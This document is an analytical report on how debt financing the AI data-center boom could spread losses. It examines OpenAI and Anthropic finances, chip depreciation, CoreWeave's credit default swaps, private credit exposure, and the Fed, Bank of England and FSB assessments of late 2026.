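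The columns aren't strictly comparable. Anthropic counts sales made through its cloud partners in full, while OpenAI counts only its own share of some such sales. "Adjusted" results also leave out some real costs. OpenAI's adjusted loss excludes $2.6 billion of pay in shares, according to 金融界's *OpenAI季度营收暴增近50%至百亿美元，但亏损仍在扩大* (2026), which cites the Wall Street Journal. Annualized revenue can mislead even investors. In October OpenAI reported a figure $20 billion lower than the one it had given them a month before, according to Landymore's *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses* (2026).

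Anthropic has come close to covering its costs. It had an operating loss of more than $8 billion in 2025, according to *Anthropic's landmark IPO filing shows 12-fold revenue jump, $518B compute bill* (Almazora, 2026). Its total loss that year was $42 billion, but *'We must pay Google the difference'* (Dina, 2026) attributes $34 billion of that to an accounting charge. By the third quarter of 2026, the operating loss was about 3% of revenue.

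OpenAI is further from making a profit. It lost $1.50 for each dollar of revenue in the second quarter and $1.09 in the third, so its revenue grew faster than its losses. But it still can't pay for computing power out of its income. It depends on investors to keep supplying money, and so do the data center owners who rely on its rent.

Anthropic's near balance might not last either, because it has promised to buy far more computing power. EconoTimes puts its purchase commitments and leases at $900.9 billion, nearly all for computing capacity and related infrastructure. About $451.6 billion of that falls due by the end of 2030, an average of more than $100 billion a year. Anthropic's revenue therefore has to rise well above its current $81 billion a year just to pay for the computing it has already ordered. Revenue would easily reach that level if sales kept growing by 47% a quarter, but growth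 has already slowed from 144% in the second quarter.

### Spending has grown too

In June 2026, Bessent praised the largest technology companies for investing $750 billion in AI that year, according to NOTUS's *Treasury Has an Internal Report Warning About the Dangers*. Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft forecast a similar amount of capital spending for the year, $720 billion to $740 billion in total, according to *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026). Capital spending is money spent on long-lasting things such as buildings and equipment, and some of this total is unrelated to AI. In the third quarter, the four companies spent more than $210 billion, 84% more than a year earlier.

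AI revenue was 15% of spending in 2025, according to the senators' figures. In the third quarter of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic together took in $27 billion, or about 13% of what the four hyperscalers spent. Other companies also sell AI, so the industry's total revenue was a higher percentage of that spending. Revenue is still far below spending after a year of very fast growth, because the hyperscalers keep raising their spending as revenue rises. All four expect to need more computing power, and Fitzgerald thinks they will probably spend a trillion dollars in 2027.

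A wide gap means lenders are relying on revenue that does not exist yet. This is not necessarily a bad sign in an industry growing this fast, since companies build for future customers, but most of the equipment bought in late 2026 will have to pay for itself in 2027 and later.

### Is the computing power in use?

Cloud companies say they can't build fast enough. *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card* (Chittum, 2026) quotes Microsoft's chief financial officer, Amy Hood, telling analysts in October, "We still have demand that exceeds supply." Microsoft also lowered its 2026 spending forecast by $5 billion because suppliers were late delivering capacity it had ordered. The delay would matter little to Microsoft if many of its machines were idle.

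Sales figures support executives' claims that demand is strong, though executives have an obvious interest in making those claims. Google Cloud's revenue more than doubled in the third quarter from a year earlier, and revenue at Azure, Microsoft's cloud business, grew by 48%. Amazon expects its cloud business to grow by more than 40% in both 2027 and 2028, which would roughly double it in two years.

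Adding these cloud sales to the revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic would be a mistake, though, because the AI developers are among the biggest cloud customers. In 2025 OpenAI paid Microsoft close to half of its $34 billion in total costs, according to capefearadvisors. That is more than OpenAI's revenue for the year. So some of Microsoft's cloud sales were paid for with money that OpenAI had raised from investors, and those sales would disappear if the investors stopped investing.

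Scarcity also depends on price. Dina reported from Bloomberg that OpenAI's sales recovered in the third quarter partly because of "aggressive price cuts", and the company still spent far more than it earned. A product may be scarce because it sells for less than it costs to make. Anthropic's results are better evidence of solid demand, since its customers now pay almost enough to cover its operating costs. But nobody can tell from a shortage in 2026 whether customers will want all the data centers due to open in 2028.

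### Which borrowers have other income?

The hyperscalers can also use income from advertising, software, shopping and ordinary cloud services to repay debt, but they have less free cash flow, which is the cash left after running costs and capital spending. Fitzgerald calculates that the four companies generated $62 billion over the year to September 2026, down 70% from $209 billion the year before. Amazon's free cash flow fell from $14.8 billion to minus $42.4 billion.

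A company can often fix negative free cash flow by building less. Alphabet, Google's parent company, had free cash flow of minus $9.1 billion in the third quarter after $51.4 billion of capital spending. Its operations therefore brought in about $42 billion, even after it paid a European fine. If it had stopped building, it would have had plenty of cash to pay its lenders. In a draft report that NOTUS obtained, Treasury analysts noted that many of the top AI companies are profitable and have healthier balance sheets than companies had in the dotcom boom.

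The hyperscalers can't quickly stop building, because they have signed contracts for years ahead. Alphabet had $924 billion of future purchase commitments at the end of September, plus $152 billion of leases that had not begun and other obligations. These total more than six years of its operating cash flow at the third-quarter rate. Some of the purchases will bring in revenue, and the payments stretch over many years, but Alphabet has less room to cut spending than one would expect from its cash flow.

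OpenAI and Anthropic have no large business outside AI. If their sales fall short, they can cut costs, sell more shares or try to renegotiate contracts. These methods work best while investors still believe in AI.

Neoclouds are the most exposed because they carry large debts and often depend on a few AI developers for their sales. OpenAI, for example, had agreed to pay CoreWeave $22 billion for computing power. If OpenAI could not pay, CoreWeave would have to find other customers and would still have to repay its lenders on time. The senators had good reason to single out neoclouds as the most likely to fail first. Their comparison of total revenue with total spending doesn't show this risk, because companies in no danger of default did most of the $400 billion in spending.

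### How long do AI chips keep their value?

The senators wrote that AI companies expect their chips to last up to six years, but that many skeptics suspect the real figure is much lower. The skeptics usually mean that newer chips will do the same work so much more cheaply that nobody will pay much for the old ones, not that the old ones will break.

The expected life affects a company's reported profits through depreciation, which spreads the cost of equipment over the years it is used. A company that buys $10 billion of chips reports an expense of about $1.7 billion a year if it expects them to last six years, and $3.3 billion if it expects three. It spends the same cash either way, but its profits look better with the longer life.

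A borrower has a more pressing problem, because it needs the chips to earn enough to repay the loan before they become obsolete. Suppose a neocloud borrows the full $10 billion and repays it in equal yearly installments. The table shows how much the chips must earn each year, after running costs, if the loan has to end when their useful life does:

| Useful life of the chips | Yearly payment at 10% interest | Yearly payment at 11% interest |
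| --- | --- | --- |
| 6 years | $2.30 billion | $2.36 billion |
| 5 years | $2.64 billion | $2.71 billion |
| 4 years | $3.15 billion | $3.22 billion |
| 3 years | $4.02 billion | $4.09 billion |

At 10% interest, chips that last three years must earn 75% more each year than chips that last six. In the worst case, the neocloud takes out a six-year loan on chips that turn out to be worthless after three years. It would then still owe about $5.7 billion and have nothing left to rent out or sell.

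Rental prices are the best test of a chip's useful life. Suppose a chip costs $40,000, including its share of the server and network, and the owner borrows all of it at 10%. To repay the loan over six years, the owner must earn about $1.05 for every hour of the year, on top of electricity and other running costs. Repaying it over three years raises that to $1.84. If customers rent the chip only 70% of the time, the owner must charge $1.50 per rented hour for the six-year loan or $2.62 for the three-year loan, plus running costs. So a six-year life is realistic only if a four- or five-year-old chip still rents for well above its running costs.

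Alphabet is on the optimistic side of the dispute. It told investors that its servers and networking equipment generally have useful lives of six years. It spent roughly $33 billion on this equipment in the third quarter, about 65% of its investment in technical infrastructure. Spreading that cost over six years adds $5.6 billion to its yearly expenses, while spreading it over three would add $11 billion. The other 35% went into data centers, which have useful lives of seven to 40 years. A building doesn't lose its value when the chips inside it do, although its owner may have to buy new chips to keep a tenant.

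The shortage of computing power also tends to keep chips in use longer. When customers can't get the newest chips, they rent older ones, and many everyday jobs don't need the newest ones. But if electricity is scarce rather than chips, the owner may earn more by replacing old chips with new ones that do more work with the same power.

Efficiency gains could make the debt easier or harder to repay. Fitzgerald quotes Meta as expecting to make its AI model, Muse, more than ten times as cost-efficient within a year. Old chips will become more productive if the savings come from better software, but will lose value if they come from better chips. In both cases Meta will need fewer chips for each task, so the rents that chips can earn will fall unless people find many more uses for AI.

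A six-year useful life, a year longer than the leases on Anthropic's chips, is plausible as long as computing power stays scarce. But lenders most need the chips to hold their value when AI revenue disappoints. Neoclouds would then have spare machines, rents would fall, and a chip that might have earned money for six years would stop earning it sooner. The senators treated weak revenue and short-lived chips as separate problems, but weak revenue could shorten the chips' useful lives.

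### What higher interest rates change

Borrowing has become more expensive since the senators wrote. The yield on 10-year US government bonds, a benchmark for other long-term borrowing, reached 5.34% on September 30, 2026, its highest level since 2002 and more than one percentage point higher than in late February. Companies normally pay more to borrow than the government does because they are more likely to default. But by September 2026, the government was paying more than the roughly 5% that highly rated companies had paid in mid-2025.

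The increase in interest rates immediately affects new borrowers and companies with variable-rate debt. A company that has borrowed at a fixed rate is not affected until it needs a new loan. An extra percentage point on $1 trillion of debt costs $10 billion a year, which is less than a tenth of the combined annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic.

Interest rates matter more for buildings than for chips, because loans on buildings run longer. On a $10 billion building loan repaid over 20 years, a rise from 7% to 8% increases the yearly payment by about 8%, from $944 million to $1.02 billion. On a six-year chip loan, a rise from 10% to 11% increases the yearly payment by about 3%.

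For a neocloud with little cash to spare, the chips' useful life matters much more than the interest rate. If it borrows $10 billion to buy chips that earn $2.5 billion a year after running costs, it can repay the loan over six years at 10% interest and keep $200 million a year. It can just about manage at 13%. But if the chips last only five years, it can't repay the loan in that time even at 10%.

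Higher rates could hurt OpenAI indirectly. It covers its losses with investors' money, and investors who can earn more than 5% from government bonds will expect a better return before they risk their money on an AI company. If they invest less, OpenAI will have less to spend on computing power, and the companies that borrowed to supply that computing power will lose some of the revenue they need to repay their lenders.

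## How could losses spread through the financial system?

A company can default on its debts without harming anyone but its lenders, who expect some defaults and charge enough interest to cover them. A financial crisis requires much more to go wrong. The senators described how a missed payment at a neocloud could lead to a shortage of credit for businesses with no connection to AI. They offered plenty of evidence for the first steps in this process but very little for the last ones.

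### CoreWeave and the price of default insurance

The letter uses CoreWeave as its example of a neocloud in trouble. CoreWeave had borrowed more than $14 billion, and its market value had fallen 46% in six weeks. Three major credit rating agencies saw a significant possibility that it would not repay its debts. The senators also pointed to the rising price of credit default swaps (CDS), which work like insurance on a borrower's debt. The buyer pays this price yearly, and the seller covers the loss if the borrower defaults. Traders quote the price in basis points, or hundredths of a percent, of the sum insured.

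In November 2025, insuring $10 million of CoreWeave's debt with a credit default swap cost about $640,000 a year (640 basis points). In December, the same protection cost $151,300 a year for Oracle's debt and $34,000 for Microsoft's.

One can estimate the chance of default from these prices. Traders usually assume that creditors recover 40% of their money from a failed company, so the seller of a $10 million swap would pay $6 million if the company defaulted. A seller who collects $640,000 a year breaks even if the yearly chance of default is $640,000 divided by $6 million, or roughly 11%. The table shows the results of the same calculation for the other prices. The November 2026 prices come from *AI债务风险骤升* by CoreWeave Inc-A资讯, a Chinese stock news account, and the CoreWeave price is the day's high.

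| Borrower and date | Yearly cost of insuring $10 million | Implied yearly chance of default |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Microsoft, December 2025 | $34,000 | 0.6% |
| Oracle, December 2025 | $151,300 | 2.5% |
| CoreWeave, November 2025 | $640,000 | 11% |
| Oracle, November 24, 2026 | $356,000 | 5.9% |
| CoreWeave, November 25, 2026 | $1,534,000 | 26% |

The real chances are probably lower, because sellers want a profit for taking the risk. If they charge twice what they expect to pay out, 640 basis points implies a chance of about 5%. The estimate also depends on how much creditors would recover. If they would get back only 20%, the same price implies 8%, before allowing for sellers' profit. Prices can also rise simply because more people want protection. Trading in Oracle's swaps reached about $4.2 billion in the six weeks to November 7, 2025, up from less than $200 million a year earlier. Some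 buyers may have been lenders who wanted to keep their loans but shed the risk.

Swap prices are more useful for comparing one date with another, and CoreWeave's have risen sharply. *What CoreWeave's CDS spike means for AI debt* (Owen, 2026) reports that the price passed 1,000 basis points in October 2026, a level that an S&P Global analyst called a general sign of distress. By then CoreWeave had more than $51 billion of debt and other obligations. Reports differ on the peak in November. *CoreWeave (NASDAQ: CRWV) Credit Default Swaps Signal 68% Default Risk* (Prior, 2026) gives a record of 1,314 basis points for November 25, well below the 1,534 in the table. Both prices are at least twice the one the senators reported.

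CoreWeave's managers said that its $104 billion backlog of orders could cover its debt commitments, according to EconoTimes' *CoreWeave Shares Fall 25% While Credit Swaps Top 1,000 Basis Points* (2026). The backlog is about twice what CoreWeave owes. But the company must also pay its running costs out of that future revenue, some of which depends on delivering capacity on time, and it relies on loss-making customers such as OpenAI.

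Investors' doubts can also make a default more likely by making new borrowing more expensive. In early November, CoreWeave's bond due in 2032 yielded more than 16%, although it pays interest of only 9.625%, according to a CNBC report cited in *What CoreWeave's 16% bond yield says about AI debt* (Owen, 2026). The yield is a guide to what a new bond would cost CoreWeave, though it doesn't change the interest on the existing one. At 16%, a six-year loan of $10 billion costs $2.71 billion a year, more than a neocloud can pay if its chips earn $2.5 billion after running costs. Loans backed by chips or by a strong customer's contract should cost less than 16%, so CoreWeave may still have cheaper ways to borrow.

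### Nvidia, CoreWeave and OpenAI

CoreWeave's troubles also matter to Nvidia, its largest supplier, and OpenAI, one of its largest customers, because the three companies have financed one another. Nvidia owns part of CoreWeave, supplies all its chips, and has promised to buy its unsold capacity through 2032. The senators cited a Reuters story whose headline values that promise at $6.3 billion. OpenAI received $350 million of CoreWeave shares as part of its $22 billion contract to buy computing capacity from the company.

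Circular financing like this can turn a small investment into much larger sales. For example, a chipmaker might invest $1 billion in a neocloud, which borrows another $4 billion and spends all $5 billion on the chipmaker's products. The chipmaker then reports $5 billion of sales, $1 billion of which was originally its own money. The sales are real, and the neocloud has the chips. But if few customers rent them, the chipmaker can lose both its investment and a buyer, and the lenders can lose much of their $4 billion.

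These deals can be defended as ordinary supplier finance. Car makers lend customers money to buy cars, and those cars still count as sold. A supplier also knows its product's resale value better than a bank does. Nvidia's promise to buy spare capacity helps a young company borrow on better terms, and the shares OpenAI received were worth only 1.6% of its contract, similar to a modest discount. On this view, it doesn't matter who financed whom as long as customers outside these deals eventually pay. Many do, as the rising revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic shows.

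The comparison with cars fails because a car maker has many customers, who seldom all stop paying at once, while much of the AI industry relies on OpenAI. Bahure, in *The economics of the AI boom*, estimates that OpenAI has promised its suppliers about $1.15 trillion over the next decade and raised more than $170 billion by selling shares, including $30 billion from Nvidia and $50 billion from Amazon. The money from Nvidia and Amazon would cover only about 7% of what OpenAI has promised, so these suppliers are funding much less of the demand than the word "circular" suggests. But the companies building data centers for OpenAI are counting on money that OpenAI has mostly not yet earned or raised.

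Nvidia's promise, like Broadcom's guarantee for Anthropic's chips, is most likely to cost the company money when its own chip sales are weak. The Bank of England's July 2026 *Financial Stability Report* lists circular financing among the reasons a single shock could reduce expected earnings at many AI companies at once.

### How much could lenders lose?

Private credit funds are the lenders that worried the senators most. The best early estimate of their exposure to AI companies comes from *Financing the AI boom* (Aldasoro, Doerr and Rees, 2026), a bulletin published by the Bank for International Settlements (BIS) two weeks before the letter. The bulletin used a commercial loan database and found that private credit funds had lent more than $200 billion to AI companies, almost 8% of all their loans. Such loans made up about 5% of the average fund's lending.

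With an average of 5% of their loans in AI, most funds could bear even a disaster in the sector. If every AI borrower defaulted and the lenders recovered 40%, the average fund would lose 3% of the value of its loans. But only about a fifth of funds had lent to AI companies. If the 5% average includes the funds that hadn't, those that had would have about a quarter of their loans in AI and would lose 15%, which a fund that had itself borrowed heavily might not survive.

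The estimate also became outdated quickly. The $98 billion of financing for Anthropic's chips in 2026 was equal to nearly half the total AI loans that Aldasoro and colleagues had counted, though banks supplied part of it. Their database may also miss loans to SPVs that look like property companies, because it sorts borrowers into categories such as artificial intelligence and cloud technology.

The funds seemed to consider AI companies about as risky as other borrowers. They charged AI companies an average of 6.2 percentage points above a benchmark rate, compared with 6.1 for other borrowers. Shareholders, meanwhile, were paying high prices in expectation of exceptional profits. Aldasoro and colleagues concluded that either the lenders were underestimating the risk or the shareholders were overestimating future income.

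Banks can lose money on their AI loans, but they can pay others to take some of the risk. The senators noted that Morgan Stanley was reportedly considering a "significant risk transfer" for loans to companies involved in AI infrastructure. In such a deal, investors typically agree to cover the first losses on a group of loans, usually up to a limit of 5% to 15% of the loans' value, in return for regular payments. If a bank buys 10% protection on $10 billion of loans and loses $1.5 billion, the investors pay $1 billion and the bank bears the other $500 million.

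The senators treated Morgan Stanley's plan as a sign that banks were trying to protect themselves from losses. It may have been, but banks also use these deals to free up capital for more lending, so a plan to make one is weak evidence that a bank expects losses. The deals may also fail to protect banks fully, because private funds often buy this kind of risk and banks lend to private funds, so losses could return to the banks through those loans. Banks have extended $220 billion of credit lines to private credit funds, according to an article by AI CERTs, a company that sells AI training. The article is about a report by the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which brings together financial authorities from 24 countries and jurisdictions.

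Some lenders and investors can absorb losses without passing them on. State pension plans in New York and Pennsylvania, for example, have invested in a $7 billion Blue Owl fund for digital infrastructure. A loss there would hurt the pension plans, and perhaps eventually taxpayers, but it wouldn't cause a run on the plans, because members can't all demand their pensions early.

### Would investors mark down other AI debt?

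The failure of a neocloud would not necessarily worry Microsoft's bondholders, because Microsoft can pay them out of its other profits. The damage would spread only if investors learned something from the failure about other borrowers, for instance that AI revenue was disappointing everywhere or that several companies depended on the same customer.

Oracle is the hyperscaler most exposed to that kind of doubt. It has a large software business, but at the end of 2025 it also had nearly four times as much debt as cash. In September 2025, the rating agency S&P rated it BBB, two steps above "junk", with a negative outlook, meaning a downgrade was possible. Some funds aren't allowed to hold junk bonds, so they would have to sell if the rating fell two steps. Oracle also shares a customer with CoreWeave: OpenAI, which has promised Oracle about $300 billion, by Bahure's estimate. If OpenAI could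 not pay, investors would have good reason to doubt both companies at once.

Investors marked down Oracle's debt before any default. *The cost of insuring against AI company defaults spikes* (DiMauro, 2026) reported that they were buying credit default swaps on both Oracle and CoreWeave in mid-October 2026. By late November, Oracle's swaps cost more than twice what the senators had found, and the cost of swaps on Alphabet and SpaceX, the rocket and AI company, had also reached record highs.

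A more expensive swap has little immediate effect on a company like Alphabet. Its existing bonds pay the same interest as before, and its swaps are still cheap compared with CoreWeave's. The best reason to expect a milder outcome than the senators feared is that most of the industry's spending comes from hyperscalers, which have profits from other businesses, rather than from its weakest borrowers. But the Bank of England warned in July that falling free cash flow makes the hyperscalers more dependent on refinancing their debt on good terms.

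### Who could run?

A run happens when people can withdraw their money from an institution faster than it can sell what it owns. The senators' argument therefore holds only if institutions with a lot of AI debt rely on short-term funding. The senators named no such institution and cited no source for this part of their argument.

Most private credit funds are less vulnerable to sudden withdrawals than banks. Aldasoro and colleagues explain that these funds usually lock up investors' money for about four to eight years, while the average loan to an AI company lasts 4.7 years. If an AI borrower defaults, the fund's investors have to wait to withdraw their money, whereas bank depositors can withdraw theirs the same day.

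Private credit is becoming easier for ordinary investors to buy, according to a presentation on the Financial Stability Board's private credit report (Hiebert, 2026). The presentation also lists "liquidity mismatch" among private credit's vulnerabilities, meaning that investors may be able to withdraw their money sooner than a fund can sell its loans. Another is "layered" leverage, where a fund borrows to lend to companies that are themselves in debt, and the fund's own investors may have borrowed too.

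Banks supply some of the shorter-term money. According to another BIS publication, *Financing the AI infrastructure boom*, they provide funding lines to the SPVs behind AI data centers, and these lines could pass on a shock if an SPV has trouble refinancing. If the SPV draws on its line in a crisis, the bank has to lend more to a weak borrower. If the line expires and the bank won't renew it, the SPV may have to sell assets or call on a guarantor such as Meta.

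The closest thing to a run might therefore be a series of banks declining to renew credit. This would be slower than a run on deposits, and regulators could follow it more easily, provided they knew which banks had lent to which funds and SPVs. The senators wanted the OFR to collect that kind of information.

### How forced sales work

Investors who use borrowed money may have to sell when prices fall. These forced sales are more likely in AI shares than in private loans, which rarely trade and have few buyers.

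Some exchange-traded funds automatically sell shares when prices fall. A fund that promises twice the daily return of a group of AI shares holds $200 of them for every $100 of its investors' money. If the shares fall 10%, the fund has $180 of shares and its investors have $80 left. To restore the two-to-one ratio, it must sell $20 of shares, which reduces its holding to $160. Other investors who bought shares with borrowed money may then have to sell too.

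In July the Bank of England put such funds at around $200 billion in the United States, compared with $15 trillion in ordinary share funds. It was more concerned about hedge funds, which are lightly regulated and often borrow to trade. Their balances with the banks that finance their share trading had risen by around 40% in a year, and many had made similar bets on chipmakers. In August Andrew Bailey, chair of the Financial Stability Board (2026), similarly warned the G20 finance ministers that borrowing in share and bond markets could amplify a correction.

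Losses on AI shares could spread through the financial system if they force investors to sell other assets to raise cash. Sales of government bonds would be the most worrying, because banks and funds use these bonds as security for loans and expect to be able to sell them at any time.

### What would happen to other borrowers?

In the last part of the senators' account, lenders that have lost money on AI stop lending to everyone else. In July, Bank of England staff published a similar scenario and estimated its effect on the British economy. They assumed that investors lose faith in AI's productivity and profits, US shares fall 45% over six quarters, and the gap between interest rates on company debt and government bonds widens by 3.5 percentage points.

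UK output fell by 2.2 percentage points. About half of that fall came through the channel the senators described, in which companies unconnected to AI pay more to borrow, and 36% came from lower share prices. The downturn would be painful, but no worse than the scenarios in the Bank's 2024 and 2025 stress tests, which UK banks had passed.

The result is reassuring about British banks but much less so about American private credit funds, which the stress tests don't cover. The mild result also depends on forced sales not spreading to government bonds. The staff found that the US and British government bond markets kept working well in the scenario, and the Bank warned that the consequences could have been more significant if those markets had come under pressure.

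Aldasoro and colleagues compared the AI investment boom with earlier booms and judged the risks "moderate". By mid-2025, US investment in data centers and chip factories had reached about 1% of GDP. The rise was similar in size to the shale oil boom of the 2010s, half the size of the dot-com boom, and less than a fifth the size of Japan's property boom in the 1980s. When such booms ended, economic growth slowed by more than one percentage point on average.

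However, the size of a boom was a poor guide to the damage that followed. The sharpest slowdown the economists found came after the dot-com boom, which was small relative to the economy. They added that a stock market crash could make the spillovers from AI larger than past booms suggest. The senators quoted that warning but left out the word "moderate". In their defense, AI investment has grown enormously since the period covered by the data the economists based that word on.

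Another reason for calm, the Bank of England said in July, was that AI companies had not yet built up much debt. At the end of 2025, hyperscalers accounted for just 3% of outstanding highly rated US corporate bonds, but by early May they had issued over 15% of the new ones in 2026. AI companies also accounted for 41% of new junk bonds that were not replacing old debt, compared with 1% of the main junk bond index at the end of 2025. If borrowing continues at this pace, a crash in 2026 would do less harm than the same crash a few years later.

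Other borrowers might suffer even without a crash. Hyperscalers need so much money that they could drive up interest rates for everyone, which economists call crowding out. The Bank of England saw little evidence of this in July. By November it thought AI investment might be contributing to higher interest rates around the world, according to Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026).

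### Regulators became more worried in November

The November edition of the Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) describes AI financing as "increasingly complex, circular and opaque". The Bank concluded that the rapid growth of this financing was tying markets more closely together, so trouble in one was increasingly likely to spread to another. It estimated hyperscalers' debts and other commitments at slightly more than $4 trillion. That sum includes leases, purchase contracts and guarantees, and EconoTimes' *Bank of England Estimates Potential Hyperscaler Exposure* (2026) stresses that it measures obligations rather than losses.

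The FSB reached a similar view at a meeting in Basel on November 16 and 17. Its members considered the financial system resilient but warned that borrowers could default if AI revenue or valuations fell short, according to 日本時事新聞's *金融安定理事会、AI投資を支える債務の急増に懸念* (2026). They were also concerned that a large shock could expose several weaknesses at once. A year earlier they had worried mainly about AI share prices, so their attention had moved toward debt, the senators' subject. The FSB's view is not fully independent of the Bank of England's, because Bailey runs both. Officials also reached it through discussion, without a published scenario like the Bank's.

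On November 18, the European Central Bank said that banks were well placed to absorb shocks but that some other financial firms were more vulnerable and had weaker safeguards, as EconoTimes' *ECB says AI valuations and debt risks threaten financial stability* (2026) reported. If that is also true in the United States, the senators were right to look beyond banks.

### The sell-off of autumn 2026

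A fall in AI shares at the end of 2026 tested parts of the senators' argument. On November 5 the Nasdaq Composite, a US share index with many technology companies, fell 5.5% and closed about 12% below its October record, The Next Web reported in *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months* (2026). Two weeks later, the companies in the index lost more than $4 trillion of market value in one week, though prices then partly recovered. After another drop on December 4, the index was slightly below its November 5 close, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks sink as AI sell-off deepens* (2026).

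At least one neocloud, CoreWeave, came under obvious strain. At a yield of 16%, its 2032 bond was worth about 78 cents on the dollar, so an investor who had paid full price had a paper loss of more than a fifth without any default. According to Owen, CNBC linked the rise in borrowing costs to new political hurdles for data centers.

Credit investors became more selective about other AI companies, but lenders had evidently not withdrawn from the sector as a whole. The Bank of England found that lower-rated AI companies had to pay a larger premium over government bond yields than before. Hyperscalers could still borrow, and the Bank expected them to sell more than $305 billion of bonds in 2026, over twice as much as in 2025. In October, the month when CoreWeave's swaps passed 1,000 basis points, banks and Blackstone agreed to the $63 billion package for Anthropic's equipment.

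Share prices and swap prices sometimes gave different signals. On November 23 Nvidia's shares rose by more than 30% after its board announced that Jensen Huang would return as chief executive. Its swaps were still among those that set records that week, according to CoreWeave Inc-A资讯. Lenders benefit less from good news than shareholders do, because a lender can at best get its money back with interest, while a shareholder's potential gains are unlimited.

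As the Bank of England had feared, forced selling also made the swings in share prices larger, as hedge funds reduced their borrowing. But the Bank found limited effects on other markets and said the British financial system remained resilient. So by late November the trouble had spread to other AI companies' debt, as the senators predicted, but not to credit for the wider economy.

The test was fairly gentle. The Nasdaq fell about 12%, far less than the 45% fall in US shares in the Bank's scenario, and investors were reacting to the risk of a neocloud default rather than to an actual one. Losses on private loans may also be slow to show up. These loans rarely trade, so fund managers estimate their value, often only once a quarter, and some of the damage from November might not appear in their accounts until 2027.

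## How much is owed, and who is exposed?

The best public count of AI debt appeared on November 13, 2026, almost ten months after the senators' letter, in the Federal Reserve's twice-yearly Financial Stability Report. The report has a section on leverage, or the use of borrowed money, called "Leverage in the Data Center Buildout". None of the five previous editions had such a section, according to *The Fed's first close look at the AI buildout finds $3 trillion* (Lichtenberg, 2026). The closest was a discussion of AI and algorithmic trading in November 2025. The new report uses data up to October 28, so it doesn't cover the November sell-off.

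### New debt and old debt

The Fed tracks "advanced computing debt," which is debt issued to pay for AI data centers and related equipment. By October 2026, borrowers had issued more than $680 billion of it that year, about five times the $130 billion they issued in all of 2023. It made up about 31% of the debt issued in 2026 by nonfinancial companies with investment-grade (high) credit ratings, up from less than 6% in 2023.

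The 31% figure excludes banks, which sell many bonds, and companies with low credit ratings, so AI makes up a smaller share of the whole bond market. But insurers and pension funds buy investment-grade bonds for safe income, and almost a third of the new ones from nonfinancial companies now depend to some extent on AI.

The Fed estimated that more than $1.1 trillion of public advanced computing debt was outstanding in October. If all of the $680 billion was public and none of it replaced older debt, borrowers took on about 60% of the total in ten months. The true percentage is probably lower, but much of this debt is very new. Many of the data centers it pays for have not opened, so a low number of defaults so far would be weak evidence that the loans are safe.

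*美联储重磅报告* (2026), by the Chinese business newspaper Yicai, reports that companies with investment-grade ratings issued most of the $680 billion. That comes to at least $340 billion. The senators had expected bond buyers to supply $200 billion by 2028, so they underestimated how much the strongest companies would borrow. The debt is therefore larger than they feared but safer on average, because these companies have other income.

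The figures are quickly going out of date. *The $50 Billion Week and the Buildout's Debt Challenge* (Moltzen, 2026) reports that four companies raised $50 billion and another 15 billion euros between October 29 and November 5, just after the Fed's cutoff. That is roughly four times the weekly average in the Fed's count for the year.

### Did seven companies owe $800 billion by mid-2026?

The Fed also looked at seven companies: Amazon, Alphabet, Broadcom, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and Oracle. EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Finds Nearly $1 Trillion in Bank AI Exposure* (2026) puts the debt on their balance sheets at more than $800 billion "through the second quarter of 2026". But Michael Barr, a Fed governor, said on November 16 that this debt "is expected to exceed $800 billion before year's end".

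Barr's version is almost certainly right. He was citing the Fed's report three days after it came out, and company accounts fit his timing much better. Leung (2026), in *No, Big Tech Isn’t Hiding $1.65 Trillion of Debt*, added up the borrowings in the filings of five of the seven companies, all but Broadcom and Nvidia, and got about $430 billion in July. For the total to have passed $800 billion by the end of June, the two chip companies would have had to owe most of the remaining $370 billion, or the other five would have had to borrow a huge amount in one quarter. The Fed's chart of the seven companies' obligations ends in the second quarter, which may be why the $800 billion was linked to that date.

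Even $800 billion is manageable for these companies. Amazon and Alphabet each took in about $42 billion from their operations in the third quarter of 2026. At that rate, together they would take in $800 billion in less than two and a half years, though they currently spend more than they take in.

### The $3 trillion that is not debt

The report's most quoted figure is for off-balance-sheet obligations. The seven companies had more than $1 trillion of leases that had not started, and more than $2 trillion of take-or-pay contracts and residual value guarantees.

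Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *How to Read an AI Headline*, recalculated the total from the filing each company made closest to June 30. The firm's sum of $3.18 trillion is slightly higher than the roughly $3.07 trillion it reads off the Fed's chart.

| Type of obligation | Amount | Share of total | Largest item |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Leases not yet started | $1.14 trillion | 36% | Microsoft, $329.1 billion |
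| Purchase and supply contracts | $1.93 trillion | 61% | Alphabet, $707 billion |
| Guarantees for other companies, at their maximum | $115 billion | 4% | Alphabet, $51.4 billion |

The guarantees, which have received the most attention, are a very small part of the $3 trillion. Nearly all of the total is rent and purchases that the companies themselves have promised to pay for. Some of that spending may have little to do with AI. Alphabet's $707 billion, for example, includes contracts for energy and content.

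The total has also grown since June. In August, Nvidia agreed to guarantee up to $105 billion at a data center campus in Ohio that the developer SB Energy is building and OpenAI will rent. Nvidia would have to pay after "specified tenant insolvency or uncured monetary default events". The guarantee takes effect as the leases begin and shrinks over 20 years. It nearly doubles the guarantees in the table, to $220 billion. Alphabet's purchase commitments reached $924 billion by the end of September. If that figure covers the same kinds of contract as the June figure, the commitments rose by more than $200 billion in three months.

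Others had produced similar totals before the Fed did. The Japanese newspaper Nikkei counted $1.65 trillion at five companies, and Leung found that a single later filing by Alphabet raised this to $2.14 trillion. By September the rating agency Moody's put the same five companies' obligations at about $2.8 trillion, up from $350 billion in 2023, according to All-Weather Media's *Moody's warns of AI credit risks* (2026). The Bank of England's estimate of slightly more than $4 trillion also includes debt. These totals use different dates, companies and definitions, but in every count the commitments are several times the debt and growing very fast.

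### Why the two sums cannot be added

The Fed warned against adding the $3 trillion to the $800 billion to calculate what the seven companies owe. It described the $3 trillion as undiscounted and "not directly comparable" with debt.

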